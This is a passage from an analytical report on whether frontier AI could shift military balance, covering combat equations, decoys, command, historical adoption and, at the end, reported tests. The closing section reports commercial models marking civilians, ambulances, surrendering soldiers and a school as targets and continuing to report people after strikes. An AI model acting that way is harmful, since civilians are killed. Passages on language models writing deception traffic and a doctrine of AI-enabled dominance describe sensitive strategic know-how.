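| Larger force | Smaller force | Square law | Linear law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950 | 300, nine times as lethal | The 950 win, with about 304 left | The 300 win, with about 194 left |
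| 401 | 200, four times as lethal | The 401 win, with about 28 left | The 200 win, with about 100 left |
| 471 | 100, nine times as lethal | The 471 win, with about 363 left | The 100 win, with about 48 left |

Real combat may fall somewhere between the two laws, and a general formula can represent this by raising each side's numbers to a power between 1 (the linear law) and 2 (the square law). The 950 beat the 300 only if that power is above about 1.91, which is very close to the square law. When the two forces cost the same, the larger one wins at any power above about 1.42, so the economic argument for numbers holds under a wider range of conditions than the famous example does.

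Data from past battles do not settle which power to use. A well-known analysis from the 1950s found that the square law closely matched American losses on Iwo Jima in 1945, but the other half of the model could not be checked because there was no daily record of Japanese losses. Later researchers had daily figures for both sides at Kursk and in the Ardennes, and found that neither law fitted well throughout. In these land battles, troops attacked, dug in, withdrew and received reinforcements, so constant kill rates were unlikely to describe them. The battles are even weaker evidence about combat between autonomous aircraft.

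### Missiles, bases and sorties

Lanchester's equations also treat combat as a continuous exchange of fire, whereas aircraft carry only a few missiles and must then return to base. Hughes's salvo equations instead treat combat as exchanges of missiles fired in batches. Losses in each exchange equal the number of accurate shots that the defender fails to stop, divided by the number of hits needed to disable one target. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* (Davis, 2025), an article from the US Army War College, draws on both models to explain why cheap drones give an advantage to the side that uses them in large numbers.

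In an invented example, 300 fighters face 950 cheap aircraft, and each fighter carries six missiles that outrange anything the cheap aircraft have. If half the missiles hit and one hit is enough to destroy an aircraft, the first salvo destroys 900 of the 950 before they can fire. If jamming or flares defeat two-thirds of the missiles that would have hit, the salvo destroys only 300, and the remaining 650 face fighters that have run out of missiles. The winner depends on range and defences, which the square law does not represent separately.

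Counting aircraft can also overstate firepower. The Mitchell Institute (2020), an American air-power think tank, said cheap uncrewed aircraft had modest payloads and might be most valuable for electronic warfare, surveillance and relaying communications. If each of the 950 carried two missiles, they would have 1,900 in total, barely more than the 1,800 on the 300 fighters. The institute wanted the US Air Force to buy large numbers of the cheap aircraft to complement its stealth fighters, not replace them.

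Distance reduces the number of aircraft in the fight at any moment. Suppose each cheap aircraft spends two hours over the battle in every eight-hour cycle of flying, refuelling and rearming, while each fighter spends two hours in every six. On average, about 238 of the 950 cheap aircraft and 100 of the 300 fighters are then in the fight. The fighters' strength is 9 × 100², or 90,000, against about 56,000 for the cheap aircraft, so the fighters, which lost the original battle, now have the advantage. For the cheap aircraft to win, the share of their time they spend in the fight must be at least about 95 percent of the fighters' share.

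Air bases can matter more than the quality or number of aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sufficiently Grave* describes an older RAND study of a hypothetical war over Taiwan, set in 2013, in which China was likely to win the air war. In the study, the fighting could be essentially over before much of the American and Taiwanese air forces had fired a shot, and even a large force of F-22s, the best American fighters of the time, would not change the outcome. Cheap aircraft on the same runways would have done no better, though aircraft that could take off without a runway might, because their owner could scatter them across many sites.

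The outcome of a long war would also depend on how quickly each side could replace its losses, which the basic equations leave out. Layton (2026) argues in *The New Heterogenous Air Force Model* that factories build crewed combat aircraft too slowly to replace losses before a great-power war is effectively over. This favours cheap aircraft, provided their engines and electronics do not come from suppliers with the same delays.

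The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), another Washington think tank, argues for quality in *Quality Has a Quality All Its Own*. The paper calls American plans for cheap uncrewed systems around Taiwan a wager, and draws attention to "virtual attrition", the effectiveness that an enemy gives up to protect itself from a superior weapon, even if the weapon never destroys anything. If the commander of the 950 held back a fifth of them to guard bases and tankers against stealth fighters, the remaining 760 would have a strength of about 578,000. The 300 fighters, with a strength of 810,000, would then win a battle that they would lose if both sides committed everything.

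Under the square law, a commander also gains by concentrating forces, but a concentrated force is easier to find and hit. Jensen (2026), in *The Art of Swarming*, observes that cheap sensors and long-range weapons have made massing forces deadly, but argues that drone swarms can restore the offensive if commanders have a clear concept for using them. A swarm could approach from scattered sites and come together only over the target. Measuring how well it could do this while the enemy jams its links would take trials, because the equations assume that all the aircraft arrive.

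### How much of this needs frontier AI

The argument that AI could let a force field more aircraft depends mostly on narrow AI. The saving comes from removing the pilot, whom a system built only to fly and fight could replace. Trials of AI-flown aircraft have begun to explore this. Scharre, in *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 talk, pointed out that most drones in the war in Ukraine were remotely piloted and so depended completely on a communications link. A force that wants hundreds of aircraft in the air cannot easily provide a pilot and a secure link for each one. Onboard autonomy would remove that limit without requiring a general-purpose model.

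Frontier AI could still affect the result by changing the inputs to the equations. It might reduce the time engineers need to design an aircraft or write its control software, which would lower its cost. It might also help a force keep more of its fleet ready. If better maintenance raises the share of usable aircraft from 70 to 75 percent, a commander has about 7 percent more aircraft and, under the square law, about 15 percent more fighting strength. A 7 percent improvement in each aircraft's lethality would add only 7 percent. These gains cancel out if the opponent makes the same ones.

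Frontier AI could matter in these ways, but the report's figures do not show that it does. An evaluator would need trial results for maintenance or engineering before putting a number into the model, and should then run it with a range of values for quality, cost and time in the fight, because the worked cases show that small changes in any of them can change which side wins.

### Hiding against finding

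AI helps a force find its enemy by combining data from many sensors, but the RAND report predicts that the enemy will be able to hide in more sophisticated ways. It bases this on a mathematical argument about how hard it is to combine the data and a simpler one about missing information.

Suppose a satellite, a radar and a radio receiver each report ten vehicles in the same area, and software has to work out which three reports belong to each vehicle. There are about 3.6 million ways to match the satellite's reports to the radar's, and another 3.6 million ways to match the radio signals to each of those, or about 13 trillion combinations in total. With twenty vehicles, the total is about 6 followed by 36 zeros. Good software does not check every combination, but with three or more sensors, every known method that guarantees the best match needs time that grows extremely fast as vehicles are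 added.

Computer scientists call problems of this kind NP-hard. According to ScienceBlog, the RAND team applies this to information fusion, which combines data from several sensors, and concludes that no amount of processing power guarantees a solution in time to be useful. Decoys make the problem harder by adding objects. They are most effective when they are close to real vehicles and give off similar signals, because many different matches then look equally plausible.

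NP-hardness describes the worst case, however, and most cases may be much easier. If ten tanks are several kilometres apart, software can match the reports by position almost instantly. Finding the shortest route through many towns is also NP-hard, yet delivery companies plan good routes every day because they do not need the perfect one. An army does not need a perfect picture either. If its software correctly locates eight of ten missile launchers in a minute, it can attack those eight without having proved where all ten are.

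An enemy who is trying to hide will not present typical cases. A delivery company planning routes has no opponent making the problem harder, but a hiding force can bunch its vehicles, copy their signals and move them when satellites are out of view. To create the hardest cases, though, it would need to know a good deal about the finder's sensors and software, and terrain and fuel limit where it can put its decoys. The theorem can't show whether real deception produces hard cases often enough to matter, so experiments are needed to find out.

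The argument from missing information is stronger. If a decoy looks exactly like a launcher to every sensor the finder has, no computer can tell them apart. According to ScienceBlog, the RAND team likewise says that even a superintelligent AI cannot analyse information it does not have. The finder has to collect new information, for example by sending a drone close enough to see whether the vehicle is made of plywood.

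Most decoys are imperfect, so the outcome depends on error rates and prices. In a hypothetical example, an army hides 50 launchers among 450 decoys. The enemy's software flags 90 percent of the launchers and 10 percent of the decoys, or 45 of each, so half the missiles fired at flagged targets are wasted. If better AI cuts the false-alarm rate to 1 percent, the software flags only 4 or 5 decoys, and the hiding army would need 4,500 decoys to waste half the missiles again. A tenfold cut in false alarms therefore favours the finder unless decoys also become much cheaper or more convincing.

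Decoys can affect a battle between aircraft in the same way. If 300 indistinguishable decoys accompany the 300 high-quality fighters, half the enemy's successful shots hit decoys, so the smaller force loses real fighters at half the rate. Under the square law, the 300 would then beat the 950 and have about 200 fighters left. The larger force's side could buy decoys too, and the advantage would go to whichever side could make convincing ones more cheaply.

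#### Deception planned by machine

A force with many decoys also has to coordinate them, and the RAND team's "fog of war machines" are software that would do this. According to ScienceBlog, the team regards past deception as haphazard and dependent on talented amateurs, even when it succeeded, as with the phantom armies that protected the D-Day landings. Software could look for the plan that creates the most uncertainty with the available decoys, fuel and time, and revise it continuously. It would sometimes deliberately reveal a real unit if that increased the enemy's confusion.

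The idea predates today's frontier models. *Military Deception* (War on the Rocks, 2019) considered whether deception might be AI's most important military use, and described fog-of-war machines, automated planners that degrade an opponent's knowledge. It also explained why software that detects fakes might fail. The software learns from genuine examples, which an army can spoil by adding signs of fakery to its own real radio traffic. The enemy might then dismiss true signals along with false ones.

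The tools for producing fakes had improved by 2026. The *Symposium on International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2026), published on the international law blog Opinio Juris, lists spoofed text and audio messages as well as synthetic radar, acoustic and thermal signatures. These fakes are meant to deceive either people or the machines that process an enemy's sensor data.

Frontier AI would probably contribute most to deception by producing the material that people are meant to read. A convincing fake headquarters needs weeks of plausible messages in the right style, in which officers complain about late fuel and refer to yesterday's orders, and a language model can write these far faster than a deception staff can. Fake radar returns require specialised software and transmitters. Deciding when to switch on two hundred decoys is a scheduling problem that narrow optimisation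 software may handle better than a general model. A frontier model could also check that the messages, movements and signals are consistent with each other. This is an inference from what such models can do, and only a test against enemy analysts would show whether the deception worked.

### Command and cyber defence

Burdette and colleagues think armed forces will keep mission command, in which senior commanders set objectives and local units decide how to achieve them, even with advanced AI. They don't expect one very capable system to direct every unit, or each unit's machines to decide for themselves. According to ScienceBlog, their reason is that information is the main constraint on command, and AI does not give everyone the same information.

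A platoon leader may see that a bridge has collapsed, while headquarters knows that an enemy column is an hour away. An AI model at headquarters could then produce an otherwise excellent plan that relies on the collapsed bridge. Better sensors and links would reduce the gap, but the enemy will be jamming those links, and a unit that has to wait for instructions cannot act when they fail. If AI also improves the platoon leader's own decisions, the disadvantages of delegating them are smaller than they used to be.

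Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command’s Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, likewise treat the difference between what each level knows as a basic feature of mission command, not a defect. They propose using AI to condense field data for commanders and to turn it into concise guidance for units at the front. This might encourage centralisation, since a commander who receives a clear summary of every platoon's situation will be tempted to direct all of them. But a detail that the software leaves out of the summary may be the one that matters on the ground.

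The prediction is most likely to fail where headquarters can see nearly everything and a few seconds decide the outcome. Air defence over a small area is a plausible case, because a central computer with every radar's data can assign targets so that two batteries do not fire at the same missile. Central control is much less suited to an infantry battle in a city, where sensors miss much of the important information.

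Frontier AI matters more to this contest than to the one between quantity and quality, because condensing reports and interpreting a commander's intentions are language tasks, which general models do well. But if information is the main constraint, a smarter model helps a headquarters less and less once it can make good use of the reports that arrive. An evaluator could test this by comparing how much staffs improve when they keep the same model but get more complete information with how much they improve when they get a better model.

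The report predicts that AI will help cyber defenders in the long term, mainly by letting programmers remove vulnerabilities before anyone uses the software. It also predicts that attackers will still be able to penetrate some networks and will gain new targets in the defenders' own AI systems. Other researchers have not reached a consensus. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. Progress in frontier AI affects cyber conflict more directly than other kinds of conflict, because writing and repairing code is among the main uses of general-purpose models.

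## What earlier technologies and military organisations suggest

The combat models assume that both sides already have advanced AI and know how to use it. Armed forces have often taken decades to reach that point with a new technology, and some never reached it. Most historical arguments about AI therefore predict slow or uneven change. Others predict a very large effect, either because some earlier technologies changed the balance of power between states or because AI, unlike those technologies, could speed up its own development.

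### Adoption capacity

Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) sets out the theory of adoption capacity, in which adopting a military technology depends on both money and the ability to change recruiting, training or operations. The aircraft carrier shows why the organisational part can be harder. As Horowitz (2018) recounts in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, the Royal Navy invented the carrier in 1918 but saw it mainly as a way to launch spotter aircraft for its battleships, which it used better than any other navy. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and turned the carrier into a mobile airfield. Even after everyone understood that this was the right use, it was difficult to copy. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed, and in 2018, after two decades of work, China's navy was only beginning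 to become competent at it.

Horowitz, writing about narrow AI, expected armed forces to resist some uses more than others. Software that sorts drone video, as in Project Maven, threatens nobody's career, but swarms that replace crewed aircraft threaten those of fighter pilots, who dominate the US Air Force. His example of such resistance is the American failure to fund the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier autonomously. By the same reasoning, a frontier model that drafts a staff's paperwork should spread quickly, while one that makes half the staff's posts unnecessary should meet much more opposition. Rapid uptake of the first would therefore be weak evidence that the second will spread as quickly.

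The theory predicts that AI's effects will be uneven, though not necessarily small, and that the strongest force may not gain the most. Horowitz warns that the United States could repeat the Royal Navy's experience of inventing a technology and then falling behind in using it.

Adoption capacity is hard to measure, and analysts may conclude that a force lacked it simply because the force failed. Horowitz acknowledges this danger of circular reasoning in arguments about military culture. When he applied the theory to suicide bombing, he used a terrorist organisation's age to measure its flexibility. Critics writing in H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum for security scholars, argue that size is a better measure. An evaluator comparing two armies should choose the measures in advance, such as how long each army took to bring its last few major systems into ordinary use.

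In *Military Power* (2004), the political scientist Stephen Biddle similarly argued that force employment, meaning an army's tactics and doctrine for using what it has, explains victory in land warfare better than numbers or technology do. Since the First World War, the most successful armies have survived enemy firepower by dispersing, using cover, firing to suppress the enemy while they move, and combining infantry, armour and artillery. An army that does this well suffers only limited damage from better weapons, which would otherwise be devastating. On this view, a model that helps a force find targets would matter most against an opponent that hides badly.

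Biddle's argument is consistent with AI having a large effect if it improves force employment, meaning how forces are used in combat. Combining infantry, drones and artillery takes coordination, and a model might help a mediocre staff coordinate them as well as a good staff would, though troops would still have to practise the movements.

### How long electricity took

A general-purpose technology keeps improving, has uses almost everywhere, and brings its full benefits only when people redesign other things around it. Factories gained little when they replaced a steam engine with an electric motor, and much more after they gave each machine its own motor and changed the layout of the building. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) argue that such technologies also change armed forces broadly and after a delay, using electricity as their test case. The table shows some of the dates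 they collected.

| Military use of electricity | First equipped | First used in war | Widespread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio on British warships | 1900 | 1904–05, between Russia and Japan | 1914, though the network was patchy |
| Radio in aircraft | 1916–18 | First World War, very ineffectively | 1938, in Germany |
| Electric firing of British naval guns | Early 1870s | 1914–18 | 1914, in about half the battle fleet |
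| Electrically powered machine guns for armies | 1950s | 1960s, in Vietnam | 1960s, in the United States |

Some of this delay came from people protecting their positions. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship. Captains who used to be out of contact for weeks would now receive orders from shore. Skills were also scarce. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer and inventor, proposed a corps of military electricians in 1890, but nobody formed one until 1898.

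Ding and Dafoe's dates support a weaker conclusion than "decades" suggests. They contrast electricity with the submarine, a narrower technology that spread quickly: the US Navy introduced the first modern submarine in 1900, and all the leading navies had substantial fleets by 1913. But British naval radio took almost the same time, going from first installation in 1900 to a working, if patchy, network by 1914. The much longer delays appear only when counting from an earlier scientific discovery, such as Heinrich Hertz's demonstration of radio waves in 1888, or when including late applications such as electric machine guns, where the eighty-year gap does not mean that armies were failing to adopt a weapon they already wanted.

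Electricity also affected at least one war long before most armies had electrified. Ding and Dafoe attribute Prussia's rapid mobilisation and victory in 1870 partly to its efficient telegraph service. A general-purpose technology can therefore matter early if it improves one function that a campaign depends on, even though its full effect takes decades. For frontier AI, that function might be planning or intelligence analysis.

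Electricity may have affected military capability most through factories. Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American manufacturing in 1899 and 55 percent in 1919. Britain had 154 military aircraft when the First World War began, and its factories were producing 30,000 a year by the end. Ding and Dafoe credit cheap electricity with such increases in production, although wartime spending and the conversion of civilian firms must account for much of the growth in aircraft output. An evaluator who had studied only armies' electrical equipment would have missed this effect.

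Contemporaries were also bad at predicting which uses would matter. Popular writers expected electric rays to destroy whole armies, but the important developments were in communications. Even Fiske, who led much of the US Navy's electrification, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". Any current list of areas where frontier AI could matter, including the six that evaluators might test, may leave out the most important one.

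Horowitz thinks commercial AI could spread rapidly and narrow the gap between armed forces, though he also describes a scenario in which costly computing or secret military research preserves the leaders' advantage. Ding and Dafoe argue instead that countries with a strong industry in the technology gain most, because a force needs engineers, suppliers and infrastructure from its own civilian economy. Russia was the first country to jam enemy radio in combat, in 1904, but it had too little electrical industry to build on that success. Its electricity production per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930.

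Neither account fully fits frontier AI. *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a Belfer Center paper by a Harvard study group, points out that smaller states can license a general-purpose model that they could not afford to build. Licensing a model is easier than importing a power grid. But Ding and Dafoe would not count the licence as adoption, just as they do not count an army's purchase of one dynamo. The state still needs people who can connect the model to its own data and repair the system when the supplier is unavailable.

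### Why advanced weapons are hard to copy

A lead in AI-assisted engineering would bring only a brief advantage if rivals could quickly copy the resulting weapons. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that copying has become much harder as weapons have become more complex. Germany built a battleship comparable to Britain's Dreadnought before the First World War, but a century later China was struggling to build fighter jets that matched American ones, despite globalisation and the information age.

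Complex machines are hard to copy because many small faults can ruin them. In War on the Rocks, Gilli and Gilli give 5.9 defects per 1,000 lines of code as an example of a rate that seems low but causes serious trouble. At that rate, a hypothetical fighter with five million lines of code would have 29,500 defects, and stolen blueprints do not show a copier how to find them all. Hardware standards are equally strict. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), Gilli and Gilli note that even a 0.1 percent chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine aircraft.

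*From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019), a reply to Gilli and Gilli, argues that export controls and patents prevent imitation, as well as complexity. It also says that Gilli and Gilli pay little attention to the arms trade, which lets countries buy what they can't build. The evidence on both sides dates from 2019, so it does not establish how far behind China's aircraft industry is in 2026.

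Frontier AI could lower the software barrier in particular, because models that write and repair code could help a newcomer find defects that once took an experienced team years to find. They would help the established manufacturer too. Engineers would still need test aircraft and flying hours, because some faults appear only when software, engine and airframe work together in flight. To test whether AI is lowering this barrier, an evaluator could compare how long similar teams take to reach a given level of reliability with and without a frontier model. This would be much more informative than comparing how long they take to produce a first version.

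AI models are far easier to copy than fighter aircraft. A government that steals or downloads a model's files has the complete model, though it still needs computers to run it. Horowitz notes that training an algorithm can take a great deal of computing, but using it takes much less. The history of weapons is therefore a poor guide to how quickly rivals will obtain good models, though it is more useful for predicting how quickly they will build reliable aircraft that use them.

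### Data and judgement

*Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) gives an economic reason to expect people to remain important. It treats AI as a way to reduce the resources needed for statistical prediction. When one input to a decision takes fewer resources, the other inputs become more valuable, just as cheaper printers increase demand for ink. According to Georgia Tech's account of the article, a decision has four parts: data about the situation, a prediction from the data, a judgement about what best serves one's goals and values, and an action.

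Suppose a model estimates the probability *p* that a column of trucks is an enemy supply convoy and not a group of refugees. A commander who considers killing the refugees nine times as bad as destroying the convoy is good should attack only if:

*p × 1 > (1 − p) × 9*

Suppose a commander considers attacking a refugee convoy 9 times as bad as letting a supply convoy pass. That commander would attack only if *p*, the probability that the convoy is carrying supplies, were above 0.9. For a commander who considers it 99 times as bad, the threshold is 0.99. If a better model raises the estimate of *p* from 0.85 to 0.95, the first commander would attack and the second still would not. The model can estimate *p*, but a person has to decide how much worse one mistake is than the other. Poor data would also make the estimate less accurate, and an enemy who knows how the model works may disguise supply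 trucks as refugee transport.

Goldfarb and Lindsay stress that companies often have plentiful data and clear goals, while armies at war may have neither. They call AI's overall effect on decision-making "indeterminate", in a passage of their article quoted by OODA Loop, a technology news site. In the abstract, as given in Mind Matters' *Study* (2022), they predict that armies using AI will become more complex, and that their data and judgement will become attractive targets. In their earlier *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), they called human judgement both an organisational strength and a strategic liability.

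This argument is strongest for the AI of its time, such as image classifiers. Frontier models also propose goals, compare options and explain trade-offs, which looks much more like judgement. A model given a commander's past orders might predict that the commander would choose 99, and the staff could then consult the commander less often. The values would still be the commander's, but the need for judgement would slow the staff less.

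Pruet and colleagues argue that researchers have recast a great many problems that people solve by thinking as problems that deep learning can solve. They add that progress has so far been greatest on problems with clear right and wrong answers, such as those in mathematics. Few problems in war are like this. A commander who rejects a plan, for example, never learns how it would have turned out.

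A shortage of wartime data affects human operators as well as AI models. In *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, a May 2026 interview in Texas National Security Review, Horowitz was asked how anyone could trust a missile-warning system trained on simulated attacks. He replied that human operators train on the same simulations, and that the system should be compared with whatever did the job before. The shortage therefore limits what a model can do, but it does not prove that people do better.

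### The case for a much larger effect

Pruet and colleagues draw a different lesson from history. Besides the chronometer and the telegraph, they cite steamships and quinine, which extended European military reach in the nineteenth century by carrying troops up rivers and protecting them from malaria. Neither was a weapon, but together they removed obstacles that better rifles could not. Frontier AI would have a comparable effect if it removed whatever was holding a force back, such as a shortage of skilled planners.

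In most of these cases, though, only one side had the technology, so the cases are better evidence about a war between an AI-equipped army and a much weaker opponent than about the balance between the United States and China.

Industrialisation is the clearest example of technology shifting power worldwide. In 1790, according to CNAS (2021), Europe and India each produced about a quarter of the world's manufactures and China about a third. By 1900, Europe's share had risen to 62 percent, while China's had fallen to 6 percent and India's to less than 2 percent. By 1914, Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80 percent of the world's land. The effect was enormous but took more than a century, so it fits Ding and Dafoe's theory and the case for a large effect equally well.

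The case for sudden change rests on AI's ability to speed up research. Pruet and colleagues observe that American private investment in AI exceeded $100 billion in 2024, while the Pentagon planned to spend about $140 billion on research, development and testing in 2025. Governments would therefore gain a research tool built with spending on the scale of their own defence programmes. In the undersea-sensing scenario, a tenfold acceleration from 2030 would compress a century of progress into ten years. By 2040, the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines would not yet have made its first deployment. Slow procurement, usually a reason to expect slow change, would make this change more dangerous because the United States could not replace the submarines in time. The opponent would still have to manufacture the new sensors and place them across an ocean.

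RAND's *AGI's Five Hard National Security Problems*, by Jim Mitre and Joel Predd, considers both sudden new weapons and systemic shifts in power. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that could do most of the tasks people do. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses that paper and Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* to list what advanced AI might produce. The conventional possibilities include huge, tightly coordinated drone swarms and automated industries that could rapidly increase production, and the list also covers cyberattacks and missile defences that could undermine nuclear retaliation.

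#### From a lead in AI to a decisive advantage

Some writers think that the first country to develop such AI could defeat every rival with little loss to itself. Amadori and colleagues call this the dominance doctrine and set out its steps. AI first takes over most AI research, so the leader's progress accelerates and followers can't catch up. The leader then uses its AI to design and produce new weapons. Finally, it uses those weapons, or the threat of them, to disarm its rivals and stop their AI programmes.

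A small lead might grow if the leader automates its research. Suppose the leader is one year ahead and each side's AI doubles in ability every year, so the leader's AI is always twice as good. If the leader then begins doubling every month, its AI will be 2¹², or 4,096, times as good as the follower's a year later, when the follower reaches the point where the acceleration began. Pruet and colleagues add that models have tended to improve at mathematics, coding and writing at the same time, so whoever reaches one important threshold first may reach many first.

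The calculation assumes that research can keep accelerating without running short of chips, electricity or experiments, and that the follower cannot steal the results. It also treats ability as a single number, but an AI system that was thousands of times better at research by some measure would not give its owner thousands of times as many missiles. Amadori and colleagues note that advocates expect AI to ease physical shortages too, perhaps by designing better chips and running factories. These steps are possible, but the survey only collects predictions about them.

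Rivals would also react before the process was complete. In Pruet and colleagues' comparison, a country that is behind has little reason to attack if AI improves gradually, but a stronger incentive to strike early if it improves abruptly, before the leader becomes too powerful. Nuclear weapons would make such a conflict extremely dangerous for the leader as well. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) presents differing expert views on whether AGI would fundamentally change the nuclear balance or mainly give more people the means to cause destruction.

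Historical comparisons do not settle whether frontier AI could change conventional military capability. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks and others, suggests that if only one country had superintelligence, its advantage might resemble that of the Spanish conquerors over the Aztecs. But the Spanish also had many thousands of indigenous allies, and smallpox killed a large part of the Aztec population, so their victory is a poor measure of what a technological lead can achieve by itself.

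### Where the comparison with earlier technologies breaks down

AI differs from electricity in two ways that could shorten the delay. Much of it is software, so a force can install a new model on its existing computers without rewiring a fleet. People can also use AI to help with the reorganisation. Staff officers could use a model to draft training exercises, find contradictions between old manuals and a new doctrine, or write the code that connects two supply databases.

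Civilian use of large AI models has spread much faster than electricity did. Pruet and colleagues reported in February 2026 that about one person in ten worldwide was using these models, which hardly anyone outside the industry had used four years earlier. But most of those people needed only a phone and an internet connection. A military unit also needs secure computers, access to classified data and procedures for when the model is wrong.

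Faster software development does not by itself speed up the other parts of military change. In a hypothetical example, an air force needs ten years to bring a new uncrewed aircraft into service: two for design and software, one for doctrine, four for building the aircraft and their munitions, and three for training units. If AI makes the design and doctrine work ten times as fast, those three years shrink to about four months, but the programme still takes more than seven years. To shorten it much further, the air force would have to build more production lines or train more people at once, and AI could help only with parts of that. A planning tool does not have to be manufactured, so a force could adopt it much sooner.

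Training may matter more for AI than for simpler tools because users have to learn when not to trust it. Horowitz describes a study he did with Lauren Kahn in which people who knew nothing about AI tended to distrust it, people who knew a little trusted it too much, and people who knew more judged it more accurately. A force that gives every officer a model and a one-hour course might therefore make some decisions worse for a while.

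These differences make the historical delay a poor forecast for frontier AI as a whole. Intelligence analysis and planning could change within a few years if commanders allow it. Weapons production is much more like the older cases. *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (Black, 2026) describes AI as a family of general-purpose technologies whose effect on the military balance likewise depends on a combination of social, organisational, cultural, doctrinal and technical factors.

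### Revolutions in military affairs

Defence analysts call the rare cases in which all these factors change together revolutions in military affairs. In such a revolution, new operations and new organisation, often driven by technology, make earlier ways of fighting obsolete. The idea grew out of Soviet writing in the 1980s about American sensors and precision weapons, which Soviet theorists feared would cancel their advantage in troop numbers. Andrew Marshall, who directed the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, adapted it to study earlier changes as well. In a memorandum quoted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, he wrote that "the revolution itself takes place only when new concepts of operation develop".

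CSET divides such a revolution into four components: the technology changes, armed forces build it into military systems, they find new ways to operate, and they change the structure of the force to suit. Germany's blitzkrieg had all four. Tanks were the new system, fast mechanised attack was the new way to operate, and commanders separated tank units from foot soldiers so that the tanks could advance at full speed.

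When CSET applied the framework to AI, it found rapid but uneven progress in the technology, some progress in military systems, and very little in operations or organisation. Neither the United States nor China had reorganised its forces because of AI. CSET concluded that a revolution was unlikely in the near term. Its description of the technology predates the 2026 models and is out of date, but better models alone do not change its findings on operations and organisation.

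The framework is more useful for organising questions than for forecasting. Analysts usually identify a revolution only after it has helped win a war, and even then they can disagree about what explains the victory. Horowitz credits both the American and the Japanese navies with seeing the carrier as a mobile airfield, while CSET argues that the American navy's particular methods and structures gave it a decisive advantage over Japan. An analyst using the same four components in 1935 could easily have misjudged which navy would gain the advantage.

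Governments can still decide now what evidence would show that AI is breaking with these historical patterns. The tests below are proposals.

| Historical pattern | Evidence of a break | Weaker evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wide military use takes decades | Within a few years, most units in a service rely on a frontier model in demanding exercises | Many people have accounts |
| Established forces protect existing roles | Headquarters abolish posts, and officers with AI skills rise to senior command | A new AI office opens beside the old structure |
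| Countries with a strong industry gain most | A country with little AI industry gets as much uplift as the leader | It obtains the same model |
| Complex weapons are hard to copy | A newcomer fields reliable aircraft or engines in far less time than earlier programmes took | It produces a design or prototype quickly |
| Judgement and data remain scarce | Staffs do better when they delegate difficult choices to a model, even while an enemy is deceiving it | The model scores well on questions with known answers |
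| Rivals catch up or adapt | The leader's advantage in fielded forces grows with each generation of models | Its lead on benchmarks grows |

A government can collect most of this evidence about its own forces, including how long its defence ministry takes to field each new model. Evidence about a rival is harder to get. CSET recommends studying new Chinese doctrine, because it shows how much importance China's army places on AI in its future force. Demonstrations deserve more suspicion, because a country could use hidden human operators to make its AI look more capable than it is, as the engineer Missy Cummings warns in *Policy Roundtable*, by Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues. Several years of changes in how an army recruits, promotes and trains its officers would be much harder to fake.

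## What controlled tests have found

Controlled tests can show, at least in part, what the models of 2026 do when given a military task, whereas historical comparisons only suggest how quickly armed forces might absorb frontier AI. No randomised trial of military staffs with and without a frontier model appears to be public, so the available evidence is less direct. Companies and auditors have tested models in isolation, the US Air Force has compared plans from software with plans from officers, and engineers have tested aircraft and boats steered by narrow AI.

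Some of these tests measure willingness, or whether a model complies with a request. Others measure competence, or how well it does the task. A model that refuses to look at satellite images will never mark a hospital as a target or find a missile launcher. A model that marks something in every image is very willing but may be useless. Willingness and competence are easy to confuse. For example, NDTV called Anthropic's models "the worst-performing" in a set of tests that mostly measured willingness.

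### Models asked to mark targets

Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) reports tests of whether commercial models would play a narrow part in an autonomous weapons system. Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov, who ran the tests, asked the models to supply the information such a system would use to decide on strikes, but not to make the decision.

The first test used a 3D scene of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine, with soldiers, armoured vehicles, civilians, journalists and ambulances, and almost 200 camera views. Models searched drone images for military targets in nearly 400 simulations, according to NDTV. In the second test, models reported whether people were visible in a long series of drone images. After each positive report, the next image showed the same place after a strike, with people lying on the ground. The third test used real satellite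 images of Minab in Iran, where a US strike in February 2026 hit a primary school beside a military complex.

*Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët*, the Albanian news site Albeu's account of the research, gives results for individual models among the 14 that Vals tested. The table shows results for five of these models under standard requests.

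| Model | Marked at least one target in drone images | Marked the school in satellite images | Stopped reporting people after seeing strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71% | 69% | At round 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 79% | 34% | Never |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 78% | 31% | Never |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% | 0% | At round 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6% | 0% | At round 7 |

The drone figures don't measure how often models targeted civilians, because the object a model marked could have been a tank. Vals does report that models often marked civilians, ambulances, and soldiers who were surrendering or incapacitated. The school figures are easier to interpret, since a model should never mark a primary school. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* explains that Vals counted the school as marked if a point fell inside the building's outline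 or a box covered the building. A model might therefore have counted as targeting the school when it only drew one loose box around the whole military complex.

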